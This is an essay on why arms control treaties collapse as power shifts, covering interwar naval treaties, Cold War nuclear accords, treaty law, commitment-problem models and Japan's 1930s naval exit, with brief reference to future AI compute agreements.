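# Why arms control treaties collapse when the balance of power shifts, and what this implies for AI agreements

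## What did these treaties limit, and in what ways can a treaty end?

An arms control treaty is an agreement in which states accept limits on their own weapons in exchange for limits on other states' weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, uses the term for any agreement to control the research, development, production, fielding or use of a weapon. Some treaties ban a weapon, some cap how many a state may hold in peacetime, and some only restrict its use in war. Rivals mostly compete without any such agreement, because they trust each other least when they most need restraint.

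The arms limits that great powers accept tend not to last. Five naval powers agreed in 1922 to cap their battleships, and those caps were gone by 1937. The United States and the Soviet Union began to cap their long-range nuclear weapons in 1972. The last of those treaties expired in February 2026, leaving these weapons without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972 (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*).

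One explanation for nearly all of these endings is that the balance of power shifted, and a treaty that had suited both sides stopped suiting one of them. If this explanation is right, it matters for artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers have begun to draft agreements to cap the computing power used to train the most capable systems. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that these researchers have concentrated on the restrictions and paid little attention to how they would loosen or end.

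### Why rivals sign

Saving money is the most obvious motive for these treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty, whose text appears in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), opens with its parties' wish "to reduce the burdens of competition in armament". They abandoned their battleship programmes and agreed to scrap ships they had already built.

A second motive is to make war less likely. Some weapons give an advantage to whoever strikes first, so a state that fears an attack has reason to strike early. *The Purposes of Arms Control* calls the removal of such temptations "stability". It cites the Washington treaty's freeze on fortified bases in the Pacific, which favoured the defender. Limits on missile defence followed the same reasoning in the Cold War. A state that could shield itself from retaliation might risk attacking, and its rival would build more missiles to get through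 the shield.

States also sign arms control treaties to gain or keep an advantage. The Washington treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of ten to six. The essay classes that ratio, like the limits placed on Germany after the First World War, as arms control for advantage. It also says that one treaty often serves several purposes, some immediate and some distant. Two governments can therefore sign the same treaty for incompatible reasons, and one may value a ratio as a lasting lead while the other accepts it only temporarily.

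Each side needs some assurance that the other is complying. Monitoring means gathering information about what a party is doing, through intelligence, satellites, reports or inspections. Verification means using that information to judge whether the party is complying. Both help guard against breakout, a rapid build-up of forbidden capability before others can respond. But CNAS notes that the openness that reassures a rival may also reveal weaknesses in a state's own forces. This transparency-security trade-off is one reason states refuse inspections even when they intend to comply.

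### The treaties

Eight treaties supply the historical evidence.

| Treaty | Parties | What it limited | In force | Ended | Who ended it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Versailles, Part V (1919) | Germany and the victors of the First World War (the US signed but did not ratify) | German army of 100,000 men; no tanks, submarines, gas or air force | 10 January 1920 | 16 March 1935 | Germany: secret violation, then open repudiation |
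| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | US, British Empire, Japan, France, Italy | Total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers; size and guns of ships; new Pacific bases | 17 August 1923 | 31 December 1936 | Japan: withdrawal, by notice given on 29 December 1934 |
| London Naval Treaty (1930) | US, British Empire, Japan; France and Italy stayed outside the tonnage caps | No new battleships in 1931–1936; tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines | 31 December 1930 | 31 December 1936 | Expiry without renewal |
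| Second London Naval Treaty (1936) | US, Britain, France | Size and guns of ships, with no cap on total tonnage | 29 July 1937 | September 1939, in practice | War overtook it; the text ran to the end of 1942 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | US, Soviet Union (later Russia) | Defences against long-range missiles: two sites each, later one | 3 October 1972 | 13 June 2002 | US: withdrawal |
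| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | US, Soviet Union (later Russia and other successor states) | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | 1 June 1988 | 2 August 2019 | US: withdrawal, after it accused Russia of secret violation and both sides suspended |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | 34 states, among them the US, Russia and most of Europe | No weapons; it opened each party's territory to unarmed observation flights | 1 January 2002 | Still in force for the remaining parties | US withdrew on 22 November 2020, Russia on 18 December 2021 |
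| New START (2010) | US, Russia | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, with caps on missiles and bombers | 5 February 2011 | 5 February 2026 | Expiry without renewal, after Russia suspended in 2023 |

Two of the eight treaties differ from the rest. Open Skies set no arms limits and is included as a monitoring agreement. Versailles restricted only Germany, which had lost the war, although the opening of *Versailles Treaty, Part V* presents German disarmament as a step towards "a general limitation of the armaments of all nations".

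The naval treaties also differed in how much building they allowed. The 1930 treaty halted battleship building for six years, while the 1936 treaty let its parties build as many ships as they liked within limits on size and gun calibre. Both London treaties contained an escalator clause, which lets parties exceed a limit if another state does so. France and Italy signed the 1930 treaty, but the UK Parliament's record of ratifications, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, shows that neither ratified it with the other signatories that year.

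### Four endings

In an open withdrawal (older texts say denunciation), a party announces that it is leaving under the treaty's own rules, and its obligations lapse after a notice period. Japan gave notice under the Washington treaty in 1934. The formal notice, reprinted in the German legal chronicle *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), is a single sentence that invokes Article XXIII and gives no reason. In a covering message, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained the policy and added that Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but all had declined. In the American reply, *Statement of the Secretary of State*, Hull (1934) regretted the decision but accepted that "any nation has the right not to renew a treaty", and noted that the limits would bind everyone for two more years.

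The later nuclear treaties placed more conditions on withdrawal. The ABM, INF and New START treaties each contain a supreme interests clause, which lets a party withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but requires it to state what those events are. The withdrawing party decides for itself whether the events qualify.

The effect of a withdrawal depends on the treaty. A two-party agreement ends when either party withdraws. The Washington treaty had five parties, but under its terms notice from any one of them would terminate it for all. Open Skies had no such rule and continued after its two largest members left.

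A secret violator instead stays in the treaty, benefits from the restraint of others and builds what it promised not to build. According to the editors' note to *The Versailles Treaty* (1919), the German army was hiding weapons and supporting an illegal paramilitary force from the start. Secret violation does not by itself end a treaty, which can stay legally in force for years while it restrains only the states that comply. The treaty ends when someone exposes the violation or when the violator no longer needs to hide it, as in Germany in 1935.

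A party suspends a treaty when it announces that it will stop carrying out its obligations while the treaty remains in force. The Washington treaty allowed a party at war to do this after notifying the others, but only until hostilities ended. Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending New START, although it was not at war with the United States, and the treaty remained formally in force for three more years.

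That treaty then expired without renewal. Letting a treaty expire is still a choice, though no party has to justify it. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that President Vladimir Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to the central limits informally for another year, and that the United States never formally answered. Nothing has replaced the treaty. The American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", but Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) found no negotiations under way in any format.

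In practice, these endings overlap. The INF Treaty ended with an accusation of cheating, then suspension, then a withdrawal that took effect in August 2019. The last column of the table therefore lists who took the formal steps, not who was to blame.

### What the law allows

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, concluded in 1969, sets out the general rules. It came too late to govern the treaties of the 1930s. The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law. The basic rule is that a treaty binds its parties and they must perform it in good faith.

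Article 54 permits exit when the treaty's own provisions allow it or when all the parties consent. Under Article 56, a party to a treaty with no provision for ending or exit may leave only if the others meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it must give twelve months' notice. Versailles had no exit clause. When Germany brought back conscription in March 1935, the Council of the League of Nations took much the same view as the later convention, that no power can free itself from a treaty without the consent of the other parties. The Wairarapa Daily Times (1935), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that the resolution passed with Denmark abstaining.

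Article 60 covers material breach, which is either a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. In a two-party treaty, a material breach entitles the other side to terminate or suspend. In a treaty with more parties, the others must act unanimously to terminate it, although a party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any innocent party may also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, which is easy to argue when one member of an arms treaty starts building prohibited weapons. A breach does not automatically release the injured parties from the treaty, and it gives the violator no right to terminate or suspend.

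Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances, offers little help to a rising state that wants to leave a treaty it has outgrown. A state may not invoke such a change unless several conditions are all met, and a rising state has trouble meeting most of them.

The change must be one that the parties did not foresee. Negotiators of arms treaties routinely consider growth and new technology, and often include provisions for them. Article XXI of the Washington treaty provided for a conference if any change of circumstances materially affected a party's naval security, and for another after eight years to consider "possible technical and scientific developments". The article let the parties renegotiate by mutual agreement but gave them no right to leave.

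The old circumstances must also have been an essential basis of the parties' consent. This condition gives the rising state its best argument, since the ten-to-six ratio plainly reflected the relative strength of the navies in 1922. But the change must "radically" transform the extent of the obligations still to be performed, and growth does not do that. A cap of 315,000 tons is the same obligation whether Japan is rich or poor. Growth increases the advantage that Japan forgoes by complying, but the article makes no allowance for that. Nor can a state rely on a change that it brought about by breaking the treaty, so a state that rearmed in secret cannot use its new strength to justify rearming openly.

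A state threatened from outside has a somewhat better claim. Finke finds it hard to anticipate what would satisfy Article 62 under an AI agreement, but suggests one likely scenario, in which a non-signatory gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the signatories. Even that claim is doubtful, because Article 62 covers only unforeseen changes, and drafters who have discussed the scenario have foreseen it. Under Article 65, a state that relies on breach or changed circumstances must also notify the other parties, normally wait at least three months, and seek a peaceful settlement if any of them objects. Strong states have seldom needed to rely on either ground, because every treaty in the table except Versailles had an exit clause or an end date.

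### What counts as a shift in power

The claim that the balance of power shifted is hard to refute unless the term is defined. Here, "balance of power" means the military strength of a treaty's parties relative to one another and to any outside state they fear. It covers both the weapons that the treaty limits and those that could offset them. It has three components, each with its own kind of evidence.

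Existing weapons are the easiest to check. The Washington treaty lists by name every battleship that each navy could keep. Counts of nuclear weapons are estimates. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) gives more than 600 warheads for China and more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia.

A state's capacity to expand its forces depends on its shipyards, factories, trained people, money and stored weapons, and on how fast it could turn them into usable force. The Treaty of Versailles limited this capacity by confining German arms production to a few factories that the Allies approved. New START left much of it alone. As the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* describes it, the treaty's cap of 1,550 applied only to deployed strategic weapons, so both sides could keep thousands of other warheads. When the treaty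 expired, Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, said that the United States had "non-deployed nuclear capacity" to draw on.

The last component is how leaders expect the first two to look some years ahead. It is the hardest to establish and the easiest to invent afterwards, so the evidence has to come from intelligence estimates, budget plans or meeting minutes written before the decision. A memoir is weak support if it attributes an exit to a threat nobody mentioned at the time.

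Current holdings, capacity and expectations can point in different directions, as they did in early 2026. China, which had never been a party to New START, held far fewer warheads than Russia or the United States. On capacity, Liang reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators of the treaty, warned that Russia could quickly move ahead in loading extra warheads onto its missiles if the limits ended. On expectations, DiNanno spoke of the "breakout growth" of the Chinese stockpile. Current holdings alone would not explain why the United States wanted China in the next treaty.

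## Why would a shift in power end an agreement that once suited both sides?

A treaty that limits two rivals' arms saves both of them money, even after one grows stronger. In principle, they could adjust the terms to the new balance of power and keep the treaty. To explain why this often fails, political scientists have borrowed from the study of war.

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that fighting destroys things both sides want, so for almost any war there is some settlement that each side would have preferred. When two rational governments fight anyway, something has kept them from finding that settlement or from relying on it. One obstacle Fearon identified is the commitment problem, in which a state cannot convince others that it will keep a promise it will later have reason to break. A growing state may promise its neighbour that it will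 never use its future strength to demand more. Once it is stronger, it will have reason to demand more anyway, and no court or police force can hold it to its word. The neighbour knows this in advance and may choose to fight while it still has the advantage.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Robert Powell, 2006) showed why the size and speed of the shift matter. A growing state can offer concessions to persuade its rival to wait, but it can hand over only what the two are dividing at the moment. If the rival expects to lose more than that by waiting, no present concession is enough. The two can adjust to slow growth through a series of small concessions, but a large and sudden shift may leave no room for them.

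Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, extend the puzzle from war to building weapons, which is also a costly way to pursue a dispute that negotiation could settle, and is far more common than war. The world's militaries consumed about 2.2 per cent of global output in 2016. The commitment problem can affect either party to an arms treaty. The party that expects to pull ahead may lose interest in restraint, and the one that expects to fall behind may want to build while it still leads.

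### A treaty in numbers

Suppose a state gets 3 a year from a treaty, counting both the money it saves and its rival's restraint. Without the treaty, it expects to get 1 a year, which is its no-treaty value. It weights each year at 0.9 of the year before. It could also cheat by building weapons in secret for a one-time gain of 5, after which its rival would find out and the treaty would end.

If the state cheats, it loses 2 a year from the following year onwards. With the weights, those losses add up to 2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 2 × 9 = 18. The state would lose 18 to gain 5, so it complies, even without goodwill towards its rival. In the table, one or two of the numbers change at a time.

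| Situation | Yearly value under the treaty | No-treaty value | Prize for cheating | Loss from ending the treaty | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 1 | 5 | 18 | Complies |
| A new weapon raises the prize | 3 | 1 | 20 | 18 | Cheats |
| The state grows stronger | 3 | 2.5 | 5 | 4.5 | Cheats |
| It outgrows the treaty | 3 | 3.2 | 5 | None (it gains 1.8) | Leaves openly |
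| It grows stronger, and the parties raise its share | 4 | 2.5 | 5 | 13.5 | Complies |

The prize of 20 represents the temptation of breakout. With growth, shown in the third row, the state gains no more from cheating than it did at the start, but the treaty is now worth little more to it than no treaty, so the threat of losing it no longer deters cheating. This happens once the no-treaty value passes about 2.44, well before the state would want to leave. Above 3, the state would be better off outside the treaty even without the prize, and it can use the exit clause. It may still hide its first steps to collect the prize before its rival responds.

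Expectations alone can have the same effect. Suppose the state's own strength has not changed, but it believes its rival will leave in two years. Cheating now would lose it only 2 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 3.42, which is less than the prize of 5, so it cheats. A treaty can therefore fail before the balance of power has moved, because one party is sure that a shift will soon lead the other to leave.

### Why the parties do not simply renegotiate

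In the last row of the table, a small concession appears to save the treaty. The state's share need not rise to 4, since anything above about 3.06 would keep it compliant. If that is right, it is odd that rivals do not make such a concession whenever power shifts.

If a state makes a concession to a rival that is still growing, the rival will be able to make the same demand again in a few years. The rival may promise that this revision is the last, but it will have reason to break that promise. A rising state has a similar problem trusting a leading one. The leader may ask it to accept a low ratio now in return for a better one later, but the leader will have to give up part of its lead to keep its word.

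The form of the concession also matters. Fearon discussed strategic territory, land that makes whoever holds it stronger, so that giving it up to satisfy a rival also helps the rival demand more. Weapons have the same effect. If the invented state receives its extra share as permission to build more ships, its no-treaty value may also rise, say from 2.5 to 3.5. The loss from cheating is then (4 − 3.5) × 9 = 4.5, the same as before the concession, so the state still cheats. Offering money or a favour in an unrelated dispute would avoid this, though governments find such concessions harder to defend at home.

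Even parties that trusted each other's promises would have to agree on how far power had shifted. A rising state has a strong incentive to exaggerate how well it would do without a treaty, so its rival has reason to doubt its claims. Often the rising state cannot resolve that doubt by revealing its strength. Coe and Vaynman cite work by David Lindsey and Branislav Slantchev showing that a state may hide its strength even when this leads to war, because an opponent who knew of it would prepare countermeasures.

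Each side also wants the better terms in any new agreement. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that a government which looks eager for arms control invites its rival to demand concessions in another dispute in return. Russian officials might hold back from nuclear talks to win concessions over Ukraine, which American officials would not want to make. Weisiger adds that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made leaders feel the danger of failure keenly enough to stop holding out, and that recent leaders have not felt it as strongly.

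Rank and status are harder to divide than tonnage. Negotiators can adjust a tonnage cap by any amount, but two navies cannot both be the largest, and a government that demands recognition as an equal does not get it from a better but still unequal ratio. Fearon doubted that such indivisible issues explain many wars, since states can usually offset a loss on one issue with a gain on another. Powell argued that even when a prize cannot be divided, the underlying problem is commitment. Two states could avoid a fight by tossing a coin for the prize, but the loser would have no reason to honour the result.

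States plan for some of this. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* tested its predictions on a random sample of agreements from four fields of international relations and found that states use fixed terms more often when they are less sure how their benefits will change. A fixed term forces the parties to revisit the bargain, but it gives them no new reason to believe each other when they do.

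### Monitoring and its price

In the example so far, a cheat is always caught. Coe and Vaynman drop that assumption and ask how well a state must be able to watch its rival before a deal becomes possible. In their model, state A monitors and state B might arm. The two states divide a set of disputed issues worth 1 in each period, and each period runs as follows.

1. A either offers B a share of the disputed issues or takes a costly action that ends the game. The action may be an invasion, air strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own.
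2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection also ends the game in conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in arms. The investment may succeed or fail. Success is permanent, and both sides learn of it at once.
4. If the investment fails, A may or may not detect that B tried. A never receives a false alarm.

Without a deal, B invests in arms whenever it can, because they would force A to make better offers. A either puts up with this or acts to stop it, and both courses waste resources. In a deal, B refrains from arming and A gives it a larger share in return. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends.

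In what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, A relies on its own spies and satellites and there are no inspections. Stripped of its subscripts, their condition for such a deal is:

**δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − P) − k**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ (delta) | The weight a state gives to the next period relative to the present one, between 0 and 1 |
| λ (lambda) | The chance that one period's investment in arms succeeds |
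| τ (tau) | The chance that A detects an investment that has not succeeded |
| k | The cost to B of one period's investment |
| W | What B can expect from then on once it is newly armed |
| P | What B can expect if the deal collapses before it is armed |
| S | The surplus from the deal: the total value of the disputed issues, 1/(1 − δ), minus what A and B would each get if the deal collapsed |

The right side is B's temptation, the expected gain from one attempt at arming minus its cost. The left side is the most that B can lose. A can give B at most the whole surplus S as a reward for complying, and can withdraw it only if A discovers the cheating. A discovers it if the investment succeeds, which has probability λ, or if the investment fails and A detects it, which has probability τ(1 − λ). The invented state made the same comparison between 18 and 5, but here the loss is reduced by the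 chance that the cheating goes unnoticed.

When A's own intelligence is too weak, B can raise τ by letting in inspectors or allowing overflights. But inspectors may also learn where B's forces are vulnerable, which would improve A's prospects in a conflict. Because of this transparency-security trade-off, an inspected deal must meet a second condition: B's openness must not help A so much that A would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the bargain. No deal is possible if compliance requires more openness than security allows.

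How big the gap between them is depends on the weapon and the state. A ban on producing the explosive material for nuclear weapons requires inspectors at a few large plants that work slowly. If a treaty allowed production and banned only the assembly of weapons, inspectors would have to search many military bases for a small activity that is easy to disguise. A country with a free press and privately owned factories reveals less by admitting inspectors than a closed country does, and this difference also matters for the inspection of AI data centres.

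### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman look for the trade-off in government records from three periods whose arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. American intelligence could not provide it, since Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war and most of its biological programme for years afterwards. Inspectors might have been able to, but they needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam's life. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss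 whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost every visit that Iraq obstructed involved such sites. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

The records are strong evidence that Saddam feared inspection for reasons other than hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off, which is harder to accept. They cite the Iraq Survey Group as proof that thorough inspection was feasible, but that group searched the country after the invasion, when there was no regime left to protect. It is also unclear whether a government trying to remove Saddam would have settled for a deal that kept him in power.

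Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and spies could easily count them. The British Admiralty saw no need for inspectors because "there can be no real doubt as to the facts in such matters". Limits on soldiers and aircraft were harder to verify, because conscripts could return to the ranks and factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft. France insisted on inspection for any such limits. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and France might then have stopped trusting the British guarantee against German attack. American officials worried about what Japan would learn from inspections about the defences of the Philippines.

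A rival explanation is that governments were trying to limit offensive weapons and spare defensive ones. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman report little support for this in the conference transcripts or in internal British and American discussions. Delegates did argue over which weapons were offensive, but they tended to call their own countries' weapons defensive. The trade-off explains the pattern of agreements well, but not the end of the naval limits, which Coe and Vaynman attribute in a footnote to later political changes in Germany and Japan.

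The Cold War offers two closer comparisons. Talks on freezing the numbers of long-range weapons failed in 1964, but similar talks, SALT I, succeeded in 1972. In between, satellites had become good enough for each side to count the other's missiles without its help. Satellites were not enough to verify the INF Treaty, because the missiles it covered travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could lose track of. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. From 1986 its negotiators worked on a narrower scheme, with intrusive inspection of a single production site and a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both sides judged the scheme good enough and safe enough, although it could miss some violations.

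Earlier scholars had blamed failed arms control mostly on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block a treaty only because the trade-off keeps its monitoring too weak to satisfy them. But their own account of the INF talks shows that how severe the trade-off looks depends partly on who is in power. Moscow dropped its objection to inspectors largely because its political leaders decided that the military was hiding waste and incompetence rather than vital secrets.

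### If monitoring gave nothing away

In Coe and Vaynman's model, some deal would always be possible without the trade-off, that is, if inspections revealed whether B was arming and nothing else of military use. This would be true however great B's temptation to cheat. They reason that with perfect monitoring, A would learn of any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. Signing would therefore leave A no worse off militarily, and both sides would save the cost of arming for as long as the deal held.

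This result depends on several assumptions. Conflict and arming must both be wasteful, or there is no surplus to share. A must be able to pay B any amount and adjust the payment each period. Most importantly, the periods must be short. The proof in the appendix lets λ and k become as small as necessary while S stays above zero, so that B can make almost no progress before A can react.

An irreversible lead does not by itself break the result, since success in arming is already permanent in the model. As an invented example, suppose δ is 0.9, so that the disputed issues are worth 10 in total. While B is unarmed, conflict would be worth 5 to A and 4 to B, and once armed B could expect 7. An investment costs 0.2 and has a 0.2 chance of success. Without a deal, A would then tolerate B's arming, which makes S about 0.71, and the condition holds if A detects at least 41 per cent of B's failed attempts.

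If the new weapons would give B 9.9 of the 10 for good, A would fight at once without a deal, so S is 1. The required detection rate rises to about 95 per cent, which is demanding but still leaves a deal possible. If B's prize goes back to 7 and the chance of success in a single period rises to 0.9, A would again fight at once without a deal, and S is still 1. But B's temptation is now 2.23, and the most it can lose is 0.9 even if A detects everything, so no amount of monitoring can save the deal.

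The last case also shows where the verbal argument goes wrong. A does give something up by signing, because without a deal it would have acted before B could arm, and under the deal it waits. When B advances in small steps, A loses almost nothing by waiting a little. But when a single step may decide the contest, an inspector can report it only after B has won. The result therefore holds even for an irreversible lead if B needs many visible steps to reach it, but fails if B can gain that lead before A can respond.

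The model also leaves out growth, since the balance of power moves only when B arms. It lets A change its offer every period, whereas a treaty usually fixes its terms for years. If B's no-treaty value rose and A's fell by the same amount, S would not change. With W also unchanged, B's temptation would shrink, and the deal would be easier to keep. The invented state cheated after growing stronger because its share stayed at 3. A shift in power endangers a treaty mainly when obstacles to renegotiation keep the terms from being adjusted to match.

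### When uncertainty helps

Doubt about a rival's future behaviour may destroy some agreements, but Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that the doubt created when a rival changes leaders or faces mass unrest makes arms control agreements more likely.

The book's data cover about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, and Vaynman notes that such agreements are only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. The statistical analysis compares pairs of adversaries, including pairs that signed nothing, and its measures of political volatility include changes of leader and cabinet, demonstrations, riots and strikes. Vaynman's 2014 doctoral thesis of the same title, which covered agreements from 1816 to 2007, found that leadership change and public unrest each made an agreement more likely after controlling for other causes.

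States reach agreements by two routes, depending on what they expect of each other. States that expect each other to show restraint may rely on informal understandings at first. When one becomes less predictable, the other hedges by asking for a formal agreement, usually with light monitoring. Vaynman's example is the 1999 Lahore Declaration between India and Pakistan. States that expect each other to cheat normally sign nothing. If upheaval in the rival's government creates some chance that it would comply, the other may risk a deal, but only with intensive monitoring. The INF Treaty followed this route after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. American officials were still arguing over the new leadership's intentions in September 1987, three months before the signing.

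This finding concerns how agreements begin, so it does not contradict the claim that shifts in power end them. The two also involve different kinds of information. Vaynman defines an increase in uncertainty as a move from a confident belief towards the middle, such as from a 90 per cent expectation of cheating towards 50 per cent, and specifies that the event causing it must make the situation less clear. A change of leader does this without changing the military balance. A visible shift in power in a rival's favour usually reduces uncertainty, because it gives the other side a clear reason to think that the rival now needs the treaty less.

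## Why did Japan leave the naval treaties in the 1930s?

In a 1922 treaty, Japan accepted a smaller battle fleet than the United States or Britain. It narrowed the gap over the next twelve years and then gave notice that it would leave. Japan's growing strength does not fully explain this decision, because American shipyards could still outbuild Japan's whenever Congress funded them, and Japanese diplomats warned their own government against starting a naval race.

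### The bargain of 1922

The Washington treaty divided battleship tonnage among the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with 1.75 each for France and Italy. Japan's limit of 315,000 tons allowed it ten ships, while the United States' limit of 525,000 tons allowed it eighteen, according to Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy*. Carriers followed the same ratio, with 81,000 tons for Japan and 135,000 for the United States. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions the parties would build none for ten years. Japan had planned a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and it gave up fourteen ships that were unfinished or only planned.

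Japan's admirals had wanted a fleet 70 per cent as strong as America's since the national defence plan of 1907, according to The Japan Society's review of Sadao Asada's history of the navy. They expected the American fleet to cross the Pacific and meet theirs in one decisive battle. Their rule of thumb was that an attacking fleet had to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the defender. A ratio of 10 to 7 would give the Americans a margin of 43 per cent, too small to attack under this rule, while 10 to 6 would give them a sufficient 67 per cent. The gap between the two ratios came to 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size allowed.

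Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and chief delegate, accepted 60 per cent but asked for limits on Pacific bases in return. Under Article XIX, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to strengthen their bases in much of the Pacific, including Guam and the Philippines. Hawaii, Singapore and Japan's home islands were exempt. Roger Dingman's history for the U.S. Naval Institute treats this exchange as the essential bargain. Without forward bases to resupply it, an American fleet would be weaker in battle than its tonnage suggested.

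Katō also thought that Japan would do worse without a treaty. If Japan tried to compete with the United States, he said, "it is a foregone conclusion that we are simply not up to it" (Maurer and Maurer 2023, *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*). A ratio would limit the Americans too, and he told colleagues, "It will be to our advantage to keep them tied down" (Costlow 2022, *Five Arms Control Lessons*). During the talks he asked the navy's senior officers in Tokyo whether he could accept less than 70 per cent. They replied that they regarded 70 as essential, but that a building race would be worse because Japan could not win it.

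The numbers support him. Jon Hoffman, a Marine Corps officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy, estimates that Japan's ratio would have been 55 per cent without any agreement. The United States scrapped nearly twice as many battleships as Japan did. Japan, the poorer country, therefore got a slightly better ratio with the treaty than it would have without one, and it saved money.

Katō assumed that the Americans would build more warships if the talks failed. President Warren Harding privately intended to threaten such a buildup, but Congress had already rejected one large naval programme and slowed another. Katō was judging what the United States could build, while his opponents in the navy later put more weight on what it was willing to build.

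Vice Admiral Katō Kanji led the opponents of the 60 per cent limit. On the day Japan accepted it, he shouted, in tears, that war with America had begun. Katō Tomosaburō, who was not related to him, became prime minister but died in 1923, and nobody of equal standing replaced him. The navy split into a Treaty Faction, strongest in the Navy Ministry, and a Fleet Faction, strongest in the Naval General Staff, which drew up the war plans.

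### Cruisers and the supreme command

The Washington treaty set no limit on the number of smaller warships, so competition moved to cruisers of up to 10,000 tons. By 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction, and the United States had 155,000. At a conference in Geneva that year, the Japanese wanted 70 per cent in these classes too. The American admiral Hilary Jones threatened them with a naval race backed by his country's "unlimited wealth" if they refused 60. But the angriest quarrel was between the Americans and the British, over the size, guns and number of cruisers. The conference ended without an agreement, and no government tried to rescue the talks.

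The stock market crash of 1929 gave all three governments a new reason to save money. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi's cabinet entered the London talks of 1930 seeking 70 per cent of American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 per cent in all cruisers, destroyers and submarines combined, and a submarine fleet kept at 78,000 tons.

The American senator David Reed and the Japanese ambassador Matsudaira Tsuneo worked out a compromise. Japan received 69.75 per cent of American strength overall and equality in submarines, but little more than 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. In exchange, the United States agreed not to finish the last of its heavy cruisers until 1938. Dingman calculates that Japan would have 72.2 per cent of American heavy-cruiser strength in 1935, and that its share would then decline. The compromise thus scheduled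 a shift in power against Japan. It also put Japan near its peak in 1935, the year the parties had agreed to negotiate the next treaty.

Katō Kanji, by now chief of the Naval General Staff, insisted on a full 70 per cent in cruisers. Hamaguchi replied that refusing the compromise would start a naval race that Japan could not win. Hamaguchi then went to the emperor, who told him to make every effort to reach a treaty, and Japan signed on 22 April 1930.

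The dispute then became constitutional. Under the Meiji constitution of 1889 the emperor held supreme command of the armed forces, and the chiefs of staff could advise him without going through the cabinet. The cabinet had settled the size of the fleet over Katō Kanji's objections, and his supporters argued that this usurped the emperor's authority. The opposition party and right-wing groups made the same accusation. Hamaguchi still won ratification on 2 October, but six weeks later a gunman shot him, and he died of the wound the next year. Over the following years Katō Kanji's allies drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts in the navy.

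### The breakdown, 1931–1936

Japan's army seized Manchuria in 1931, and in 1933 Japan announced that it was leaving the League of Nations. Meanwhile, American naval building had almost stopped. From 1923 to 1932 Congress authorised one carrier, 22 other surface ships and six submarines, and President Herbert Hoover requested no new ships. Franklin Roosevelt reversed this policy in 1933 by using economic recovery funds to start building. In 1934 the Vinson-Trammell Act authorised a fleet up to the full treaty limits, which meant building more than a hundred ships over eight years.

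The United States could build up to its limits without breaking any treaty, but this mattered to Japan, which had nearly filled its own quota in some classes of ship. By Hoffman's count, Japan had 79,000 tons of aircraft carriers in 1936, just under its limit, while the United States was more than 50,000 tons below its own. Japan's carrier tonnage was therefore over 93 per cent of the American figure, but would fall to about 60 per cent once the United States filled its quota.

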